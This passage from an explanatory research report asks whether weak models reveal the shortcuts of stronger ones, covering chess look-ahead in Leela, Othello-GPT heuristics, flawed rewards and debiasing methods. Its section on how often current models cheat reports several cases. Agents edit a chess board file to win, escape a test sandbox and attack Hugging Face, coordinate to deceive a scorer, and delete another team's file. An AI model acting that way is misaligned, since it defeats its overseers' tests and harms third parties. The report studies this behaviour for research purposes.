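Small models raise a different concern if, as Olah conjectured, models become harder and then easier to interpret as they improve. A moderately weak model would then be about the worst place to look for rules that a better model would use. In Hubinger's 2019 account, Olah expected models to stop getting easier to interpret at around human-level performance, when their concepts would remain clear but become unfamiliar to people.

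In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah says he drew the conjectured curve for a talk in about 2017 and warns readers not to take it too seriously. He based it on what he describes as qualitative, unsystematic observations of image networks. He found a classifier of handwritten digits easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. Large convolutional networks were perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet was noticeably clearer. The later comparison of nine image networks, which found little or no improvement in interpretability with accuracy, is better evidence and counts against the second half of the curve.

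Nanda's objection to the first half is that tiny transformers are fairly easy to interpret. The network that learned modular addition is an example. One participant in the discussion suggests that words and numbers allow cleaner algorithms than images do because they come in separate units.

The post's author had defended the curve by suggesting that one-layer transformers are simple enough to fall before the valley, while large language models are still in it. This is possible, but it makes the conjecture hard to test, because one can always say that a confusing model hasn't reached the far side. So far, there is little sign that language models become easier to interpret as they improve. *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the field, reports that methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025.

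Another participant suggests measuring how many of a model's abilities researchers can explain, rather than what share. Researchers may understand a one-layer transformer almost completely, but it can't do much. They might be able to explain more abilities in a better model, even if those made up a smaller share of what it can do. Part of the conjecture would then still hold, though this is a different claim from the one about clearer concepts.

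The reason a weak model is confusing matters more for predicting shortcuts than the shape of the curve does. Olah lists several possible reasons. If the original idea is right and the confusion comes from a mixture of bad heuristics, a better model would probably replace many of them, so a list of the weak model's heuristics would soon be out of date. Another possibility is that the network overfits, learning peculiarities of its training examples. In that case, more varied data might clear up the confusion without a larger model.

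Olah thinks the main cause in language models is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A weak model could then contain many of the same features as a better one, but in a form that is hard to separate. With better tools for reading the weak model's rules, researchers might find that they carry over quite well to the better model.

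A model that researchers can interpret completely may still be a poor guide to a better one. In the bracket experiments, none of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule that many of the two-layer networks followed, so even a complete analysis of the one-layer networks would not have revealed it.

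## Mechanisms and shortcuts that need a capable model

A weak model may lack the mechanism for a task altogether, and chess is a more realistic example of such a task than brackets. A network can choose decent moves by recognising patterns on the current board, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. But in some positions the best move looks bad until you consider the moves that follow. If only strong networks handle these positions, studying a weak one will reveal pattern rules but little about how the strong ones succeed.

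### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. The full engine also uses a search program that tries out possible continuations, but the researchers studied the network alone. The network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability, and even without search it has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so researchers can examine the information held at each square.

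They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn immediately captures it. White's rook can then give checkmate on h4. A simple rule against losing pieces would reject the knight move.

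The weaker network also helped with the patching experiments, which need an altered version of each position. If the two versions differ a lot, almost everything inside the network changes and patching reveals nothing specific. The researchers therefore generated many small random alterations, such as adding or removing one piece, and kept those that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's output. This probably excluded alterations that affected a simple pattern rule in both networks, since they would have changed the weaker network's output too.

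This procedure isolates whatever lets Leela solve puzzles that the weaker network can't. That might be look-ahead, or it might just be better pattern recognition, so the researchers looked for signs that Leela uses information about particular future moves.

They measured the effect of each intervention as the fall in the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the move's probability. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move in the example is the rook's move to h4. Patching the square where the third move lands, in layer 10, reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. That is enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they left out this square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, and took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. That averaged only 0.55, enough to go from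 50% to 37%.

The effects also came in a sensible order. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's square dominated in the late layers.

One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In 29.8% of puzzles, this was the strongest of the head's 4,096 connections between squares. Deleting it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than deleting the other 4,095 together. That is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million numbers in the network's attention patterns, but it was smaller in most puzzles.

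The researchers also found 22 heads that attend to squares a knight's move away, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. When they stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from reading the square where that piece would land, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use these heads to work out what a piece could do after it has moved.

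Jenner and colleagues think these heads probably do simpler work too. A weaker network might use a knight head only to find what a knight attacks now, and a stronger one might reuse it to find what the knight would attack after it moves. In that case, interpreting the weaker network would reveal a component of look-ahead but not look-ahead itself. Checking this guess would require comparing the heads in the two networks.

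Finally, the researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, on Leela's internal states. Given the square where the first move lands, it scores every square *y* as a possible landing square for the third move:

score(*y*) = (*U* **h**ᵧ) · (*V* **h**₁)

Here **h**ᵧ is the network's internal state at square *y*, **h**₁ is its state at the first move's square, and *U* and *V* are tables of numbers the probe learns. The square with the highest score was correct 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe shows the information is present, and the patching experiments show that Leela depends on information at the same square.

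Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in the selected puzzles. However, the selection favoured sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker when the squares differed. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one sequence of moves per puzzle, so they can't tell whether Leela compares several.

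These puzzles were chosen so that the weaker network fails all of them, so even a complete explanation of how it handles them would explain only its mistakes. The weaker network was useful here for choosing the inputs on which to study the stronger one.

### Heuristics in a nearly perfect Othello model

Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, seems to be a strong network that uses heuristics rather than a proper algorithm. Trained on sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello, it predicts which moves are legal next. Only about 0.01% of its top predictions are illegal.

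A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour. The network receives only the list of moves, so it has to work out where the pieces are. Simple probes can read from its internal state whether each square is empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent. When researchers edit this state, the network's predictions change to fit the edited board. This is good evidence that the network tracks the board, but it doesn't show how the network does so.

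A team investigated this in 2024 and concluded that the network probably uses a bag of independent heuristics, much like the one found in Llama3-8B's arithmetic. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares, B4 and C4, are occupied, one rule pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is wrong in some positions because it ignores whose pieces are on B4 and C4. The network then takes more layers to reach the right answer, as other rules outweigh the mistake.

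The clearest evidence comes from neurons that detect legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of pieces that make some move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. The team treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and scored it with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As in the memorisation forecasts, false alarms lower precision and misses lower recall. The team found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. Each neuron detected a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in just three layers covered 75.2% of all patterns, and lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

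Ablating these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely affected other moves. The effect is modest, but the network divides its probability among all the legal moves, so each gets only about 10% when there are ten. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by an average of 15 points, which suggests that the neurons there lower it. The evidence that individual neurons detect patterns is therefore stronger than the evidence that the network relies on any one of them, perhaps because several neurons detect the same pattern.

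The team could not rule out that the network also uses one concise algorithm. They also worried that Othello-GPT is much too large for its task and has room to store many special rules, whereas a smaller network might have to learn a more general algorithm. If so, the smaller network would have the more concise algorithm, contrary to the usual expectation, and a researcher who interpreted it first would wrongly expect to find the same algorithm in the larger one.

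Several readers replied that such rules may be close to the best that this kind of network can do. The network has only eight layers, too few to replay a game of up to 60 moves and update the board after each one. It also can't save a finished board after one move and start from there after the next, because a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for the current and previous moves. If the network finishes the board for move 20 in layer 6, that board is available at move 21 only from layer 7, which is too late to build the next board from it. The network therefore has to use partial information that is probably right. If these readers are correct, a better network of the same depth would probably still use many partial rules, but with fewer gaps between them.

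One reader also questioned whether many local rules are an alternative to an algorithm. A fast parallel circuit has to check every square at once, so even an orderly program built this way would look like a mass of separate checks. On this view, the test is whether a short description could generate all the rules. One sentence about trapping a line of pieces, for instance, generates all 1,036 legal patterns. It is not yet known whether the network's rules for tracking the board have a similarly short description.

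### Exploiting a flawed reward

Greater skill can also make new shortcuts available. In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Designers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, something easier to measure. Reward hacking means earning the proxy reward in a way that defeats what the designers wanted.

Training penalises the grass rule for recognising cows when a photograph shows a cow on a beach, but a flawed reward keeps reinforcing a reward hack. There may be no examples that discourage the hack, so whether an agent learns it depends largely on whether the agent is skilled enough to find it.

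In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated settings. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on the true reward, which represented what the designers wanted. Here is one example from each setting.

| Setting | True goal | Proxy | Result with larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Short journeys and smooth driving | High average speed replaces short journeys | True reward falls suddenly |
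| Epidemic policy | Balance health, economic and political costs | Ignores political costs | True reward falls suddenly |
| Insulin treatment | Low expected cost to the patient | Low medical risk | True reward falls gradually |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | High game score | Survive while shooting as little as possible | True reward rises |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four cases. In the clearest example, a car tries to join a busy highway. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped on the ramp and never merged.

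A made-up example shows why this earns more reward. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all eleven then travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stops and never joins, and the other ten travel at 30, the average rises to 300/11, or about 27.3.

In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but could be politically damaging. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, this treatment cost more overall.

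They measured capability mainly by the number of weights, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. More precise actions in the traffic simulation left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Better infection data in the epidemic simulation had a similar but smaller effect.

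Whether misalignment appears can depend on how an agent becomes more capable. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement. Longer training first increased both the proxy and true rewards, then reduced the true reward. Yet Pan and colleagues list this proxy among the four that did not cause misalignment, apparently because larger networks did not show the same decline. Someone who compared only small and large networks would have missed the problem.

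The larger traffic networks earn more proxy reward but do worse at the task the designers had in mind, so which network counts as more capable depends on whether we judge by the proxy or the true reward. Interpreting the small network, which does better on the true reward, would reveal a sensible way of merging, but it might give no hint that a larger network would stop the car.

Some of the smaller networks may already have contained early signs of the exploit. Pan and colleagues measured what the agents did rather than their internal computation, so we can't tell from their experiments. They recommend better interpretability methods to catch new behaviours before they dominate.

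Weak agents can also make a flawed reward look safer than it is. Pan and colleagues compared the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of an agent from the first 1% of training and 30 runs of the agent with the highest proxy reward. The two rewards were strongly and positively correlated in most cases, but less so for the trained agent. A designer who checked the proxy only on the early agent's behaviour would have overestimated how well the proxy would work later.

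The Riverraid example in the table is an exception to the general trend. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points, even though the proxy discouraged shooting. Some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued. Extra skill therefore makes more exploits possible, but it can also help an agent earn a flawed reward without using an exploit.

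### How often current models cheat

Language models now work as agents that can run programs and edit files, which gives them many more ways to exploit a test. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Palisade in which models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs and never won normally. In one run, it edited the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

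These models are weak at chess but capable enough with computers to cheat. Weakness at the intended task can even increase the incentive to cheat, because the honest method doesn't work. A network that only plays chess, such as Leela, has no comparable exploit for a researcher to find, however well it plays.

Some exploits now require a lot of skill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

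The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task. The cheating rates below are from *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), which is in Chinese.

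| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, and with that many runs, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little by itself.

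In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, published a wider comparison called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 20 models on ordinary tasks and averages their cheating rates over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines Gray Swan's published figures with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
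|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The most recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic have low cheating rates, so cheating doesn't have to increase as models improve. But the results don't show that it simply declines with capability either. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are both leading models with reports dated a day apart, yet Neon's rate is ten times Astra's. Differences between developers may reflect how they train against cheating as much as how capable their models are. Small differences near the top of the table are also uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

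The AISI and Gray Swan rates aren't comparable because the tasks and definitions differ. Some of Gray Swan's examples need little skill, such as when an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts of cheating reflect what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model's behaviour.

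Even the same model can cheat at very different rates in different circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested six leading models in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

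### From cheating rates to mechanisms

A cheating rate combines ability with willingness. As a rough approximation,

cheating rate = chance of finding an exploit × chance of using an exploit once found

A model that finds an exploit in 10% of runs and uses it in half of those runs cheats 5% of the time. So does a model that finds one in every run and uses it in 5% of them. More capable models tend to find exploits more often, and training against cheating should reduce how often models use the exploits they find, so the overall rate of cheating can rise or fall.

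The predictions for the two models differ. If the first becomes more skilled without becoming less willing to cheat, it will cheat more often. Interpreting it now might reveal a general tendency to exploit tests, but not the particular exploits it can't yet find. The accidental habits that Tülu 3 learned at all three sizes were easier to forecast from a small model because they required little skill.

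It is unclear whether training replaced the second model's cheating rule or only overrode it. Vaid's results suggest that a low cheating rate doesn't guarantee that the rule is gone. The jump to 94% could be partly because the teammate's cheat showed the agent how to cheat. However, the effect carried over to a new problem where the agents had no earlier submissions to copy. On that problem, 70% of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

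AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in the reasoning they wrote while working, which limits how much that reasoning can reveal about the mechanism. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Ablating the components that normally prevent cheating would test more directly whether the rule survives, but researchers would first have to find those components.

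## Using a weak model to find a better model's shortcuts

Some training methods use a weak model's answers to find a stronger model's shortcuts, without looking inside either model. Researchers usually call this debiasing, because they call shortcuts in training data dataset biases. The methods assume that when a weak model is confidently right about a training example, a stronger model would solve that example by the same shortcut. If weak models' shortcuts were unrelated to those of better models, these methods shouldn't work, so their results are a practical test of this report's question.

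### Reweighting the training data

Most of the methods follow the same four steps:

1. Train a weak model on the task.
2. For each training example, record the probability the weak model gives to the right answer.
3. Reduce the weight of the examples it finds easy.
4. Train the main model on the reweighted data, then discard the weak model.

Much of this work uses MNLI, a dataset of about 433,000 sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The dataset has two well-known shortcuts. Pairs that share many words are usually entailments, and pairs whose second sentence has a negation word are usually contradictions.

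Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, describe a simple version of step 3:

weight = 1 − weak model's probability for the right answer

Here are three invented examples for a weak model that relies on shared words.

| Sentence pair | Right answer | Weak model's probability for it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tall lawyer thanked the judge." / "The lawyer thanked the judge." | Entailment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
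| "The train left an hour late." / "Passengers had to wait." | Entailment | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "The lawyer thanked the judge." / "The judge thanked the lawyer." | Neutral | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If the main model starts equally uncertain about all three pairs, the last now accounts for 60% of its training loss and the first for 3%.

Suppose a dataset has 90 pairs like the first and 10 like the last. The shared-words rule is right on 90% of them. After reweighting, the 90 easy pairs have a total weight of 4.5 and the 10 conflict examples have 9.8, so the rule is right on only 31% of the total weight. Training on the reweighted data therefore does little to teach the main model this rule.

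A common alternative, product of experts, adds the two models' scores together during training but changes only the main model. With two possible answers, the pull on the main model's score is

pull = 1 / (1 + e^(*w* + *m*))

where *w* and *m* are the weak and main models' scores for the right answer. When *m* is 0, the pull is 0.05 if the weak model is confidently right (*w* = 3), 0.5 if it is unsure (*w* = 0) and 0.95 if it is confidently wrong (*w* = −3). The main model therefore learns mostly from the weak model's mistakes.

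### Four ways to make a model weak

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used product of experts to combine a small model, TinyBERT, with their main model, BERT-base. TinyBERT had 4 million weights and reached 67% accuracy on MNLI, while BERT-base had 110 million and reached 84%. The researchers tested the result on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. Half of the pairs are entailments, and the other half are conflict examples for the shared-words rule.

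Utama and colleagues instead limited the data, training another copy of BERT-base on only 2,000 MNLI examples as their weak model. After one pass through a small sample, such a model relied on shortcuts but gave its answers low probabilities, which would make the weights nearly uniform. They therefore trained it for three passes, until it was right about 60% to 70% of the time and highly confident in most of its answers. They did the same with 500 examples for the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

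Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained two image networks side by side and exaggerated what one of them learned early. They multiplied each example's usual effect on that network by *p*^*q*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the right answer and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. With *q* = 1, an example at 90% gets nine times the multiplier of one at 10%, so the network keeps reinforcing the first rule that works. The main network then gives each example

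weight = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + main network's loss)

If the losses are 2.0 and 0.5, the weight is 0.8.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) stopped training a model early, listed the training examples it got wrong, and then trained a new model on data that repeated those examples many times.

The table gives one result for each method, comparing ordinary training with the debiased model.

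| Method | Source of weakness | Conflict examples | Ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanh and colleagues | Small size | HANS pairs that aren't entailments: 26.7% → 56.4% | MNLI: 84.5% → 81.4% |
| Utama and colleagues | Little data | Questions with similar words but different meanings: F1 of 17.6 → 69.9 | Ordinary questions with different meanings: F1 of 92.9 → 86.7 |
| Nam and colleagues | Exaggerated early learning | Digits in unusual colours: 44.8% → 74.2% | Digits in their usual colours: about 100% → 80% |
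| Liu and colleagues | Early stopping | Waterbirds on land: 72.6% → 86.7% | All bird pictures: 97.3% → 93.3% |

The gains on conflict examples are large. Across four datasets, Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 16.2 percentage points, but lowered overall accuracy by 4.2 points.

These methods should lose some accuracy on ordinary examples, because the shortcut helps there. They also give less weight to much of the training data, which can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Utama and colleagues tried a variant that lowers the main model's confidence on easy examples without giving them less weight. It raised overall HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 67.7% with little loss on MNLI, so the loss in the other methods seems to come at least partly from down-weighting the data.

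### Known shortcuts in the weak models' answers

The weak models found shortcuts that people had already identified. Sanh and colleagues categorized 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong. In 43%, TinyBERT predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it predicted entailment and the sentences shared at least five words. These two patterns covered 86% of the errors, but it would help to know how often they occur in MNLI generally, since long sentences often share five words.

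HANS provides better evidence. TinyBERT got only 0.4% of the conflict examples right, which means that it answered "entailment" almost every time.

Utama and colleagues checked whether this depends on the particular run. They trained ten weak models on different random samples and divided the MNLI test examples by whether a simple hand-built model could solve them. When the hand-built model used word overlap, the weak models got 79% to 85% right on the examples it could solve and 56% to 59% on the rest. When it was given only the second sentence, they got 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. The paper also reports one rare run in which the weak model never did better than random guessing.

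Both teams were looking for shortcuts they already knew about. Sanh and colleagues also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led TinyBERT to predict a contradiction, but they didn't investigate whether the same was true of BERT-base. A weak model can help researchers find suspicious examples, but they still have to work out what the examples have in common.

### When the weak model learns too much or too little

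The methods depend on the weak model having learned the shortcut and little else. Nam and colleagues tested this by training their biased network without exaggerating its early learning. That network then learned something about the digits as well as their colours, and the main network's accuracy on conflict examples was 44.4%, about the same as with no debiasing.

When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a model of 41 million weights, the main model failed in a stranger way. It got 97% of the HANS conflict examples right, but only 3% of the HANS entailments and 28% of ordinary MNLI examples, which is worse than guessing among three answers. It seems to have learned the shortcut in reverse, treating shared words as a sign that the first sentence does not imply the second. Someone who tested it only on the HANS conflict examples would think the shortcut was almost entirely gone.

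Stopping too early also causes problems. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results when they trained the first model for 40 to 60 passes through the data, but worse results outside that range. An undertrained model makes mistakes of every kind, while an overtrained one has memorised its training examples and makes too few mistakes to be useful. A suitable stopping point may not exist if the network learns the shortcut and the core feature together, as in the staircase experiments by Qiu and colleagues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the shortcut first if the shortcut is common and strong enough compared with the core feature.

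Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point using a validation set in which people had labelled both the shortcut and the right answer. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on a hair-colour task where gender was the shortcut. A small number of labelled pictures was enough, 119 in the case of Waterbirds. But the researcher has to know the shortcut before tuning the weak model to find it, so the method is much less useful for discovering unfamiliar shortcuts.

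### Tests on larger language models

Most of these experiments used BERT, which is tiny by current standards. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller provide some evidence about larger models in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025). They first repeated the older methods on BERT-base. Using a weak learner like the one Sanh and colleagues used raised average accuracy on conflict-heavy tests across three tasks from 50.7% to 62.4%, and early stopping raised it to 62.2%. But the weak learner improved accuracy on data from different domains by only 0.2 points. It seems to have corrected particular shortcuts without making the model much better at the task overall.

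Their own method also starts with a small model's mistakes. For each example the small model gets right, they find one with the same label that it gets wrong, then mix the main model's internal representations of the two:

mixed representation = (1 − *λ*) × easy example + *λ* × hard example

where *λ* is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The main model has to reach the right answer from this mixture, in which the shortcut is weaker.

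| Main model | Ordinary training | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3% | 70.0% |
| T5-3B | 70.8% | 77.3% |

These are averages over five difficult test sets. T5-3B, an older Google model with 3 billion weights, gained at least as much as BERT-large. This suggests that a small model's mistakes can be informative about a much larger one, although the mixing itself may account for some of the improvement. With ordinary training, T5-3B still got about half the examples wrong on a test of paraphrases where word overlap is misleading, scoring 51.2% compared with 42.9% for BERT-large.

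More recent language models also learn shortcuts during fine-tuning. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) examines three models already trained to follow instructions. The method subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, breaks the difference into components and removes the weakest ones. This reduced reliance on shortcuts while preserving accuracy on the task. The method works without a weak model, so the paper doesn't test whether a weak model could have predicted these shortcuts. But the result suggests that part of what a language model learns about a shortcut can be separated from what it learns about the task, as in the small networks with planted shortcuts.

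Methods that rely on a weak model are harder to apply to the largest current models, which acquire most of their abilities before fine-tuning. These models may already have a good way to solve an example that a small model can solve only by a shortcut, and discounting that example would then waste useful data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) notes that keeping a separate weak model also increases the resources needed for training.

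### The same answers from different words

On the HANS conflict examples, the weak model, TinyBERT, answered "entailment" 99.6% of the time, and the main model, BERT-base, did so 73.3% of the time when trained normally, without debiasing. Someone who had found the shared-words rule in TinyBERT and used it to predict BERT-base's answers would have correctly predicted its errors on nearly three quarters of these examples. This is good evidence that the two models share a behaviour.

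Improvement after debiasing is weaker evidence, because reweighting can help in other ways. Only 19% of the Waterbirds examples that Liu and colleagues repeated in training came from the worst group, waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on water, which the shortcut classifies correctly, were also overrepresented, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. Removing waterbirds on water from the repeated examples lowered accuracy on the worst group by 6 points. On a dataset of online comments, balancing the labels worked about as well as a leading method that uses full information about the shortcut.

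The particular pictures the early model got wrong hardly mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random picture from the same group, accuracy on the worst group fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. For the method to work, the weak model's errors have to be on the right kinds of picture, but the two models don't have to get the same individual pictures wrong.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested more directly whether the models solve easy examples in the same way. They took sentence pairs that both TinyBERT and BERT-base labelled correctly, removed one word at a time, and measured

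effect of a word = score for the right answer with the word − score without it

They then compared how all the words in each pair affected the two models. They used human judgements of 1,000 examples across their experiments to decide how large a difference had to be to count. The models relied on clearly different words in 32% of the easy MNLI pairs and in close to half of the easy pairs in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In one pair, the weak model based its answer mostly on "never", while the main model also used "worked" in both sentences.

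The weak model's cues matched the main model's on roughly half to two thirds of the easy examples. This agreement is useful, but the mismatches mean that the methods discount many examples for the wrong reason. Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out that a main model relying on different words may still be using a different shortcut. Matching words would not establish a shared mechanism either, because removing a word shows only that the answer depends on it.

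Accuracy on a new dataset can also be misleading. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly question-answering models relied on seven shortcuts, such as expecting the answer near words from the question. Debiasing often reduced reliance on the targeted shortcut but lowered accuracy on other datasets, and some models that relied more on a shortcut did much better on those datasets. This seems to be because the datasets share many of the same shortcuts. Conflict examples for a particular shortcut are therefore a better test than new data in general.

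### The shortcut inside a debiased model

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that debiasing a model often makes the shortcut easier to detect inside it, even when the model answers conflict examples correctly.

They trained simple classifiers to read the shortcut from BERT's internal representation of a sentence pair. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell whether the second sentence appeared within the first, as "The lawyer coughed" does in "The judge behind the lawyer coughed". They measured how easily it could do this by

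compression = bits needed to send the answers by guessing / bits needed with the model's representation

A higher number means that the representation makes the shortcut easier to read.

| Model | Accuracy on matching conflict examples | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on MNLI | Not tested | 1.9 |
| Ordinary training on MNLI | 6.5% | 3.2 |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 13.2% | 3.9 |
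| Reweighting with TinyBERT, both models trained together | 57.6% | 4.7 |

The model that handled the conflict examples best also had the most readable shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov found a positive correlation between the two in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and two of the positive ones are weak. But they saw the same trend on MNLI when they varied the strength of a single method. It uses

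weight = (1 − weak model's probability for the right answer)^*γ*

so a higher *γ* discounts easy examples more severely. As they raised *γ* from 1 to 4, the shortcut became easier to read.

One plausible explanation is that a model has to recognise shared words to discount them. The reversed shortcut that Sanh and colleagues produced with their larger weak model is an extreme case, since answering "not entailment" whenever the words match requires detecting the match. Recognising the pattern could also be useful for other reasons. For example, a model that handles negation correctly needs to detect the word "never", even if it no longer predicts a contradiction from that word alone.

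This result makes it unlikely that debiasing usually replaces the shortcut. The model may override the shortcut or reuse its word-overlap detector as part of a better method. Korakakis and colleagues argue that methods of this kind mainly change the final layer that turns representations into answers, which would fit with overriding. In either case, finding the detector inside a debiased model would be poor evidence that the model still answers by word overlap.
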